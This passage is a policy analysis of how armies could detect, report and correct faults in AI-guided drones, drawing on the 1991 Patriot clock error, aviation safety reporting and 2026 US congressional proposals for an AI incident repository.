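Large drops in the hit rate are much easier to detect, and finding a drop from 50 to 40 percent takes only about 385 sorties with each version. Rare safety failures are practically impossible to detect by comparing hit rates. A fault that sends one drone in 1,000 to the wrong target lowers the hit rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting that would take about 3.9 million sorties with each version. The Unmanned Systems Forces would need four and a half years to fly them at their autumn pace.

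The formula also assumes that only the software changes. On 13 November, when Russia attacked in fog, the Unmanned Systems Forces reported hitting 437 Russian soldiers, down from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. Growth can also hide a fault. The monthly figure rose from 13,468 in September to 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, as Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports. If a bad update had cut the hit rate from 50 to 48 percent in November, the total would have dropped by one hit in 25 and still set a record.

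An army can remove most of this noise by flying both versions in the same sector on the same days, ideally assigning them to crews at random. It would have to log the software version for every flight.

### When the enemy changes the conditions

Ukraine's small drones went through eight phases in four years, about one every six months, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study by the French think tank Ifri. In 2024 both sides began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed, which made much of the earlier contest over radio links obsolete. The study describes electronic warfare as a continuous contest driven by software.

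A correct lesson can therefore become outdated, just as a model trained to spot one fake launcher loses its advantage when the enemy changes the fake. In the example with 1,000 sorties a day, the fix arrives after 44 days, so it would be useful for most of a six-month phase but only half of the three-month cycle that participants described at Brave1's 2023 conference.

The enemy can also make a fault more frequent. Suppose Russian units discover that a certain painted pattern makes the lock slip, and they paint it on so many vehicles that the fault rate rises from one in 1,000 sorties to one in ten. At 1,000 sorties a day, the Ukrainians would probably have a useful report within hours, but they would have 1,400 failures if the fix took 14 days. Better reporting would hardly help, because the fault would already be obvious.

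### The Patriot clock fault of 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Two weeks earlier, the Army had learned of the software fault that caused the failure. The fullest public account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), for which auditors checked the Army's explanation against the program's code.

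The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf it faced Scuds at about 3,750 miles per hour, and batteries stayed in position for long periods. When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be a moment later and processed only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed that it was a Scud and could track it.

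The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time. The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert into seconds. In binary, the digits of one tenth never end, like those of one third in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second.

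| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances in GAO's table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the range gate would shift by about 575 metres after 100 hours, still far too much for the Patriot to track the missile.

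Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had chosen not to because they feared the recorders could shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which changed the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The office knew a Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grew in proportion to time, so a battery would reach that point after about 20 hours.

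Army officials did not make this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said a software change was on its way. The message did not define "very long" because the officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to stop tracking.

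When the Scud arrived, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, five times the limit. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

The Army had taken five days to produce the fix and another ten to deliver it. Officials blamed the delivery time on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. A drone maker can now send a file in minutes, but someone still has to install it on drones that may already be in a dugout at the front.

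The Army could have told its Patriot crews on the first day to restart their systems every eight hours, which would have kept the shift to about 20 percent. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A battery could not have defended anything while it restarted, but neighbouring batteries could have taken turns. Restarts might not have saved the soldiers, because a working Patriot could still have missed the Scud.

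Reporting worked in this case. One user with good instruments found the fault, and a single report was enough because every battery's clock drifted in the same predictable way. The Army lost the benefit of this early warning because it delivered the fix slowly and sent crews a notice that left out the one number they needed. A single report would not reveal a fault as clearly in a recognition model that fails once in 1,000 flights.

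### Reporting share, lag or number of copies

Adding more copies of a faulty weapon makes the first useful report arrive sooner but does not change how many failures occur before it. Failures during the lag between that report and the fix rise in proportion to the number of copies. If one sortie in 1,000 fails, 10 percent of failures are usefully reported and the lag is 14 days, the two groups of failures are equal at about 2,100 sorties a day. Better reporting prevents more failures than a shorter lag in fleets below that rate, and fewer in fleets above it.

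At 1,000 sorties a day, doubling the reporting share cuts total failures from 44 to 29, while halving the lag cuts them to 37. At 14,500 a day, doubling the reporting share cuts total failures only from 233 to 218, while halving the lag cuts them to about 132.

The type of failure matters as much as the size of the fleet. Crews notice misses. If software loses its target on one flight in 20 and crews correctly report half of those failures, an army needs only about 120 sorties to be 95 percent sure of at least one report. At 1,000 sorties a day, the fault would then cause 700 more misses during a 14-day lag before a fix. For a common performance failure, the lag matters far more than reporting.

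Strikes on the wrong people are more likely to go unreported, because crews that have lost their video may not know about them, and crews that do know have reasons to keep quiet. If an army receives a correct report of one such strike in 100, about 300 must occur before it has a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one report. With the same fault rate and lag, that many would occur during the lag only if the faulty software flew more than 21,000 sorties a day, which is more than Ukraine's entire July total. For rare safety failures, the reporting share is therefore probably the most important of the three factors unless the lag lasts for months. The real share is unknown, but it would have to be well above one in 100 to change that conclusion for a fleet the size of any single Ukrainian system.

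### Staged release

Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users first, and extend it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. An army could do the same with guidance software.

No realistic trial before release can replace this step. If *n* test flights produce no failure, a tester can be 95 percent sure only that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*, so 600 clean flights rule out faults more common than one in 200. This approximation breaks down with very few flights, but an exact calculation shows that three clean attempts, the maximum in Ukraine's 2026 trial of guidance modules, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

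Suppose 200 of the 1,000 daily sorties fly the new version. If the reporting share stays at 10 percent, the army still has to expect 30 failures before it can be sure of a report, so it will wait 150 days instead of 30. The smaller rollout helps after the report, when about three more failures occur during the lag instead of 14.

Staged release works much better if the army watches the first group closely. A second drone could film every attack, the modules could send tracking data to the pilot, and analysts could review every miss. If that raised the reporting share to 80 percent, which is optimistic, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one report within 3,750 sorties, or 19 days. About seven failures would occur instead of 44, four by then and three more during the lag.

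However, everyone else has to wait for the new version. If it raises the hit rate from 40 to 50 percent, the 800 sorties a day still flying the old one lose 80 hits daily, or about 1,500 over the 19 days. Those hits protect Ukrainian soldiers, and a commander could reasonably refuse to give them up. A three-day stage would give up only about 240 hits and still reliably catch any fault that occurred at least once in 160 sorties. Three days seems a sensible minimum for routine updates, with longer stages for changes to how the software chooses or recognises targets.

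Releasing an update in stages also gives a lessons-learned system a chance to correct a fault before most units have flown with it. If a maker sends a new version to 100 units on the same day, nearly all of them will have used it within a week, so a system with a two-week lag can't catch the fault in time. If 20 units get it first, the other 80 avoid the fault while the army investigates. Those 20 should include ordinary brigades and different kinds of terrain, because elite crews in open country may never trigger a fault that appears under trees.

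In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, recommends investing in test environments, rewarding candid feedback from users and quickly discarding failures. These recommendations share some ideas with staged release, though Steckler does not propose it. Steckler also warns that gutting the Pentagon's capacity for testing could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI. If that is right, a few days of caution may lead to wider use later.

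### Stopping use

An army that cannot fix a fault quickly can still order units to stop using the weapon, so that failures continue only until the order reaches them. With 4,800 sorties a day and a 14-day correction lag, the fault causes about 97 failures. An order that takes effect within a day would cut that to about 35. Like the Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot launches, the order would not require anyone to know the cause.

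Whether switching guidance off is worthwhile depends on what the failures are. Suppose drones hit 50 percent of the time with guidance and 20 percent without, and crews fly 1,000 guided sorties a day. Switching guidance off for 14 days would mean giving up 4,200 hits to prevent 14 failures. If the failures are misses, this would make no sense. If they are strikes on civilians or friendly troops, the army would give up 300 hits for every wrongful strike it prevented, and many commanders in a war for national survival would refuse.

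A narrower order can change that calculation. If all the failures happen in one situation that accounts for a twentieth of attacks, such as locking on to a vehicle with others close beside it, the army could ban only those locks. It would lose 210 hits over the two weeks and prevent the same 14 strikes, which is 15 hits lost for each strike prevented. An instruction to restart every Patriot after eight hours would have been an order of this kind. Someone has to identify the trigger before the army can issue such an order, so an early diagnosis can be worth more than a faster software update.

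It is unclear who in Ukraine could give such an order. The general staff could presumably forbid a particular module, but it would need a way to reach every brigade that had bought one.

The power to stop use could also reduce reporting. If a single report might take away a unit's best drones, its crews have a reason not to report. In the example with 1,000 sorties a day, a stop order prevents at most 14 failures. If fear of such orders halved the reporting share from 10 to 5 percent, the number of failures needed for a 95 percent chance of a report would rise from 30 to 60, so the lost reports would allow more failures than the order prevented. Crews would have less to fear if restrictions were narrow or if the army replaced any drone it withdrew.

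## Reporting systems proposed for military AI failures

Crews have good reason not to report failures if they think they will lose their drones or careers for it. Civil aviation had the same problem with pilots half a century ago, and American legislators have used its solution as a model for military AI rules. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would require the Pentagon to set up a central incident repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and to follow aviation's reporting practices as far as practicable.

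### How aviation safety reporting works

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines.

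The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, then set up a programme for pilots to report such mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA passed the work to NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish them.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant who notices something unsafe sends NASA a description. At least two analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report. They may phone the reporter for details before removing names and other identifying information. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. NASA puts many of the other reports in a public database and retells some of them in a monthly newsletter. NASA cannot order changes, but the FAA can issue airworthiness directives that bind every operator of an aircraft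 type.

The FAA may not use reports sent to NASA to punish the people who sent them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it still records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, as long as the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates accidents.

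NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports and now receives about 100,000 a year, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient. It is harder to show that the reports have saved lives, because although airline deaths in the United States have fallen greatly since 1976, engines, simulators, collision warnings and air traffic control also improved over that period.

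The crash of a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air in October 2018 shows where reporting can fall short. A faulty sensor led the aircraft's flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and 189 people were killed. The day before, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, cut off the automatic trim and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they recorded disagreeing speed and altitude readings but not what they had done to save the aircraft.

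Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling every operator how crews should respond to the fault. Its analysts estimated that without a correction the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, before the new software was ready, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

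In the other case, the near misses were on record, but the FAA did not act on them. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times since October 2021. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

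### What war takes away

Pilots have a personal interest in reporting hazards because the next crash could kill them, whereas a drone crew is usually kilometres away from whatever its drone hits. After a malfunction, an airliner normally lands with its crew, its recorders and the faulty part on board, while a single-use drone destroys most of the evidence. Airlines also know which software each aircraft carries, and it rarely changes, but a drone brigade may receive a new version every week.

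Militaries can protect people who report failures and keep the analysts independent even in wartime. The US armed forces already do something similar for aircraft accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak freely, while a separate board gathers evidence that commanders may use for discipline. But neither board is likely to investigate when a single-use drone misses in combat.

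Aviation's protection for people who report errors would also help less after the worst drone failures, even if the Pentagon copied it exactly. A strike that kills the wrong people corresponds to an accident, and the FAA's waiver of penalties does not cover accidents. Protected reporting mainly reveals near misses, so an army would still need an agency like the NTSB to investigate the deaths.

### The Pentagon's 2023 repository

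In November 2023 the Pentagon published a "Responsible AI Toolkit" that listed about 70 aids for people building or buying AI. One was an AI Incident Repository, which would hold a "collection of AI incidents and failures for review", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*. Staff could not use it yet because it was still in development. Meanwhile the toolkit linked to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms such as self-driving cars hitting pedestrians.

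Evidence from 2026 suggests that the repository never became a working record for the whole department. In June the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents. Kelly's Senate bill would "establish" a repository and the House draft would "establish" a reporting programme, and neither text mentions an existing one. This does not rule out a small or classified collection within the department.

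The 2023 announcement included no legal duty to report. A toolkit can give staff a place to file reports, but people who are busy or worried about blame need a stronger reason to use it. The 2026 proposals would make reporting a legal duty.

### Where the proposals stand

Two of the proposals are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises most military spending. The House and Senate each write a version and then negotiate a common text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 to 9.

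Both bills then ran into disputes unrelated to AI. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposing it because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A week earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*), short of the 60 votes needed.

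By 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was preparing to attach the defence bill to a measure that would keep the government open after 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that Thune thought the text could come out that weekend but negotiations were continuing. As of 5 December no incident repository is law, and the negotiators could keep one version, merge the two or drop both. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, its supporters will have to start again.

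### The House and Senate texts

The House proposal, section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would add a permanent AI incident programme to the law governing the armed forces. The details below come from the draft the committee released in late May. Members later considered amendments, so the version that passed in July may differ.

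Kelly's separate bill, S. 4682, covers autonomous weapons more broadly and includes the repository in section 6.

| Step | House section 1501 (May draft) | Kelly's S. 4682 |
|---|---|---|
| What people must report | Unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, materially worse performance, events that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, and exploitable weaknesses | Malfunctions affecting the use of force, unintended behaviour, failures of human control, and the choice of a wrong target even if the weapon never fired |
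| Evidence | Timely access to logs, system data and model information | Weapons keep records of target selection and operators' actions, as far as practicable |
| Protection for reporters | No retaliation on the basis of a good-faith report "alone" | A way for operators to raise concerns without fear of reprisal |
| Analysis | An official whom the Secretary of Defense designates | The Secretary, with no office named |
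| Passing the lesson on | Guidance, alerts and recommendations | "Appropriate findings" go out across the department |
| Correction | A plan, and a check before further use, in cases that need a department-wide response | Retesting after significant software updates, for weapons that select targets without supervision |
| Reports to Congress | Yearly until 2031, unclassified with an optional secret annex | A classified briefing at least twice a year |

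The Senate Armed Services Committee put a third version into its own defence bill. The committee's summary lists a "centralized incident reporting repository" among new rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the repository would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These are almost the same categories as in Kelly's bill. The association reports that the committee largely followed a bill by the senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons and also adopted substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, so the idea has support in both parties.

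### What the texts would record

Under Kelly's clause on wrong targets, a crew would have to report a lock that slipped from one enemy truck to another, because the weapon engaged a target against its commander's intent. Ukraine's points scheme counts that error as a success. The crew would also have to report a lock that jumped to an ambulance for a second before the pilot called off the attack. The House text probably covers both events, since either could foreseeably have led to serious harm, but crews would have to judge that for themselves.

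Near misses can reveal a fault before it has killed many people. In the lag model, if an army receives a correct report of one wrongful strike in 100, about 300 such strikes must occur before it has a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one report. Suppose the same fault also makes the lock jump to a wrong object and back 20 times for every wrongful strike, and crews report one jump in 20. The army then receives an average of one extra useful report per strike and reaches the same 95 percent chance after about three strikes. The ratio of jumps to strikes is invented, and some faults may give no such warning. But when crews don't see the wrongful strikes, even a modest flow of near-miss reports would help more than perfect honesty about those strikes.

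The two texts also differ in which weapons they cover. Kelly's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes a drone whose pilot picks the target, but the repository also covers "artificial intelligence capabilities", which should include terminal guidance. The House relies on a general legal definition of AI, which clearly includes a neural network that recognises vehicles. It less clearly includes software that follows fixed rules, such as the Patriot software that classified a Tornado as a missile in 2003. Kelly's text would cover the Patriot whenever it was in automatic mode.

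The House text and Kelly's bill each include a provision on evidence that the other lacks. The House text would give analysts access to logs but would not require a weapon to keep any. Kelly's bill would require the records, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", and a manufacturer could argue that keeping any is impracticable on a cheap drone that explodes. To close this gap, the Pentagon would have to require in its contracts that modules transmit basic tracking data while the link lasts.

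Neither text mentions the software version, without which analysts cannot tell whether a run of failures came from an update or from chance. Section 1512 of the House draft requires the Pentagon to track the version history of AI, but only for systems on the department's central computing platforms. The requirement would therefore cover a chatbot used by Pentagon staff but not a drone unit's guidance software.

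Local civilians are often the most likely to know about a wrongful strike, but neither reporting system lets them submit reports. The House's protected process is open to troops, civilian employees and contractors. Kelly's bill would partly make up for this by creating a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office to coordinate investigations, restoring some of what the Pentagon dismantled in 2025. The Senate committee's bill does not go as far, and its section on civilian harm calls for a report on the Pentagon's progress in carrying out its existing instruction on the subject, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

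### Who would find the cause and order the repair

Under the House text, a designated official would receive all the reports, put them in a standard form and look for trends. This would improve on the arrangements GAO audited, in which most of the services did not look for trends. But the official would work for the department that bought the weapons, whereas NASA's analysts have no stake in the FAA's decisions or in any airline's reputation. Neither the House draft nor Kelly's bill provides staff or money for the analysis.

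The official would sort each case by whether it needs a response across the department, within one programme or locally. Only department-wide cases would require a written plan of correction and a check before the weapon goes back into use. For cases within one programme, the official would coordinate whatever response the Secretary thought appropriate, such as retesting or restrictions.

These categories describe how widely the department must respond, not how much harm the fault can do. A guidance module that several services fit to different drones would probably fall into the top category. A fault that killed allied soldiers but affected only one type of Army drone might count as a matter for that programme, and nobody would then have to check the fix. The draft contains no wartime exemption, and an official under pressure to keep a useful drone flying could avoid a suspension by placing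 the case one level lower.

The department must validate that the measures "have been implemented", but not that they worked. If engineers retrained a model that loses track of trucks under trees and every unit installed the new version, the department could truthfully certify that the measure was in place even if the drones still lost track of trucks. The text also refers to the measures in the plan "if any", so a plan could contain none. Adding the words "and have corrected the fault" to the requirement would make it the strict test for a lesson learned.

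Kelly's bill does not require anyone to correct a particular fault once it has been reported. Its main safeguard, section 4, requires the Pentagon's operational test office to certify an autonomous weapon before the armed forces field it, and requires retesting after any significant update. That section applies only to weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision, so the terminal-guidance drones behind most of the known failures would not need certification.

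Neither text sets a deadline. The House text requires "prompt" reporting, and Kelly's bill leaves the timing to the Secretary. The US command rules that GAO examined gave units 45 days to enter observations, and many missed that deadline. Airlines and manufacturers typically have a few days at most to report serious defects. A 24-hour limit for reporting suspected strikes on the wrong people would be reasonable for a fault that 1,000 drones a day could repeat. The first report would need only the time, the place, the weapon, its software version and what the crew saw.

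### Secrecy, allies and foreign drones

Much of any repository would have to be secret, for the same reason Ukraine withholds its combat data. Kelly's bill leaves this to existing classification rules. Analysts could find a fault that the crews flying the drone never hear of, unless the Pentagon sends them a plain instruction and classifies only the explanation.

The House's annual report would show legislators and the public how many incidents people had reported and how the department had classified them. The number would be hard to interpret, because a rise might mean worse weapons or more honest crews. NASA warns against using its own reports to calculate accident rates for the same reason. But zero reports from a force flying thousands of AI-enabled drones would almost certainly mean that people were not reporting incidents.

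Both texts apply only to the department. A Ukrainian crew whose American drone hits the wrong vehicle has no duty to tell the Pentagon and no protected way to do so. If an engineer from the manufacturer sees the failure, the House text might cover it indirectly, because contractors could report a weakness in a system that American forces also use. It is unclear whether they would have to, since the draft does not settle who must report, as Wiley Rein pointed out.

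The Senate committee's bill would create a US–Ukraine working group on defence innovation, which the committee says would focus on drone technology. Failure reports would be an obvious subject for the group, though the committee does not mention them in its description. Ukraine would probably want something in return for its reports, such as American test results on the same modules, and both sides would have to agree on who else could see the data.

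A US law can require American officials to report failures of foreign drones the Pentagon buys, but a company abroad may hold the logs and old software versions. American contractors may also withhold these as trade secrets. The Senate committee's bill would help a little by making contractors justify restrictions on technical data. With foreign suppliers, the Pentagon would have to secure access in the purchase contract, because it would have little leverage afterwards.

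### The objections

Wiley Rein criticized the House definitions from the contractors' side, calling them "incredibly broad" and noting that they extend to harms the draft does not define. It also suggested that companies might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if every weakness could lead to a report, and that this would slow the military's adoption of AI.

The complaint about breadth has some merit. If an army flew 1,000 guided drones a day, half missed, and each miss counted as materially worse performance, it would produce 500 reports a day. NASA receives about 275 a day from all of American civil aviation. Analysts would be overwhelmed, and crews would learn to fill in the form with as little thought as possible. The remedy is to log ordinary misses automatically, along with the software version, and ask people to report only strange or dangerous behaviour.

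The point about unfinished models is weaker. A company that hides a prototype's faults from its customer only postpones the argument until soldiers are using the weapon. The House draft does not distinguish between faults that engineers find and fix in their own laboratory and faults that appear at the front, though it would be reasonable to treat them differently.

Wiley Rein objected that the draft protects reporters too little. The draft promises only that they won't be punished based on the report "alone". If a crew reports a strange target lock and an investigator then finds the video, a commander could punish the crew based on the video. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA waives the penalty even when it has independent evidence. The House text also does not promise to remove names, and the report goes to the reporter's own employer, so in a small unit everyone would know who sent it.

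Kelly's bill would protect operators who raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls, but its repository section has no immunity clause. The Pentagon could provide immunity if it closely followed the instruction to copy aviation. The Senate committee wants congressional auditors to study whistleblower protection in the department, which suggests that the senators are not confident in the current protections.

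A better clause would name an outside body to receive reports and remove names from them. It would waive punishment for honest mistakes that a crew reports within a few days, but not for deliberate attacks on civilians. Some careless crews would escape punishment, and commanders might object to this. But if a fault goes unreported, commanders cannot punish anyone for it either, and the next crew will meet it without warning.

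### Testing or banning first

The basic argument for putting prevention first is that an incident repository can provide lessons only after something has gone wrong, and the first evidence of a wrongful strike may be a death. On this view, an army should find faults on a test range, retest weapons after every significant change, and keep out of service any weapon it cannot test well enough.

Kelly's bill contains much of this programme. Besides certification, it would require independent testers to attack each weapon with jamming, false signals and other tricks before the armed forces field it. The test office would have 18 months to publish standards, including measures of reliability, for AI components in autonomous weapons. The House draft puts more emphasis on speed. Section 1513 would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 within a year to include procedures for "rapidly fielding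 capabilities following material changes" to software or models. The section also requires testing in proportion to risk, so the two approaches could coexist, but the Pentagon would decide how much testing is enough.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports independently to Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Senate committee's text would also make the office responsible for checking that AI weapons perform as expected against enemies who adapt. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress adds this duty and accepts the funding cut, the office will probably have to rely on manufacturers' own tests or approve weapons after a superficial look.

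Even a well-funded office could not ensure safety through testing alone. Ruling out a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, so a module updated every week would need more than 400 a day. Engineers can replace many of these flights by running each version on recorded footage, which is cheap and quick, but the footage shows only conditions that have already been encountered. Testing is good at catching common faults, but field reports are needed to catch rare ones and failures caused by new enemy tactics and countermeasures. Reported failures also supply footage for regression tests.

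Others favor prohibition. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Unlike incident reporting, a ban does not depend on crews reporting honestly or video surviving. The Senate committee's text would also forbid AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a use for which nobody proposes learning from incidents because the first could be catastrophic.

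Most of the known drone failures involve terminal guidance, which a ban would still allow because a pilot picks the target. A ban would also bind only the countries that accepted it, and both armies in Ukraine are moving towards more autonomy.

Narrower limits, such as the ban on locking on near other vehicles or a rule confining the software to areas that civilians have left, could apply to these drones. Such rules reduce harm even from undiscovered faults, which neither a repository nor a test can do. Commanders could impose them from the day a module arrives and relax them as evidence builds up. That evidence would have to include the number of successful flights as well as failures, but neither the House draft nor Kelly's bill requires a count of flights.
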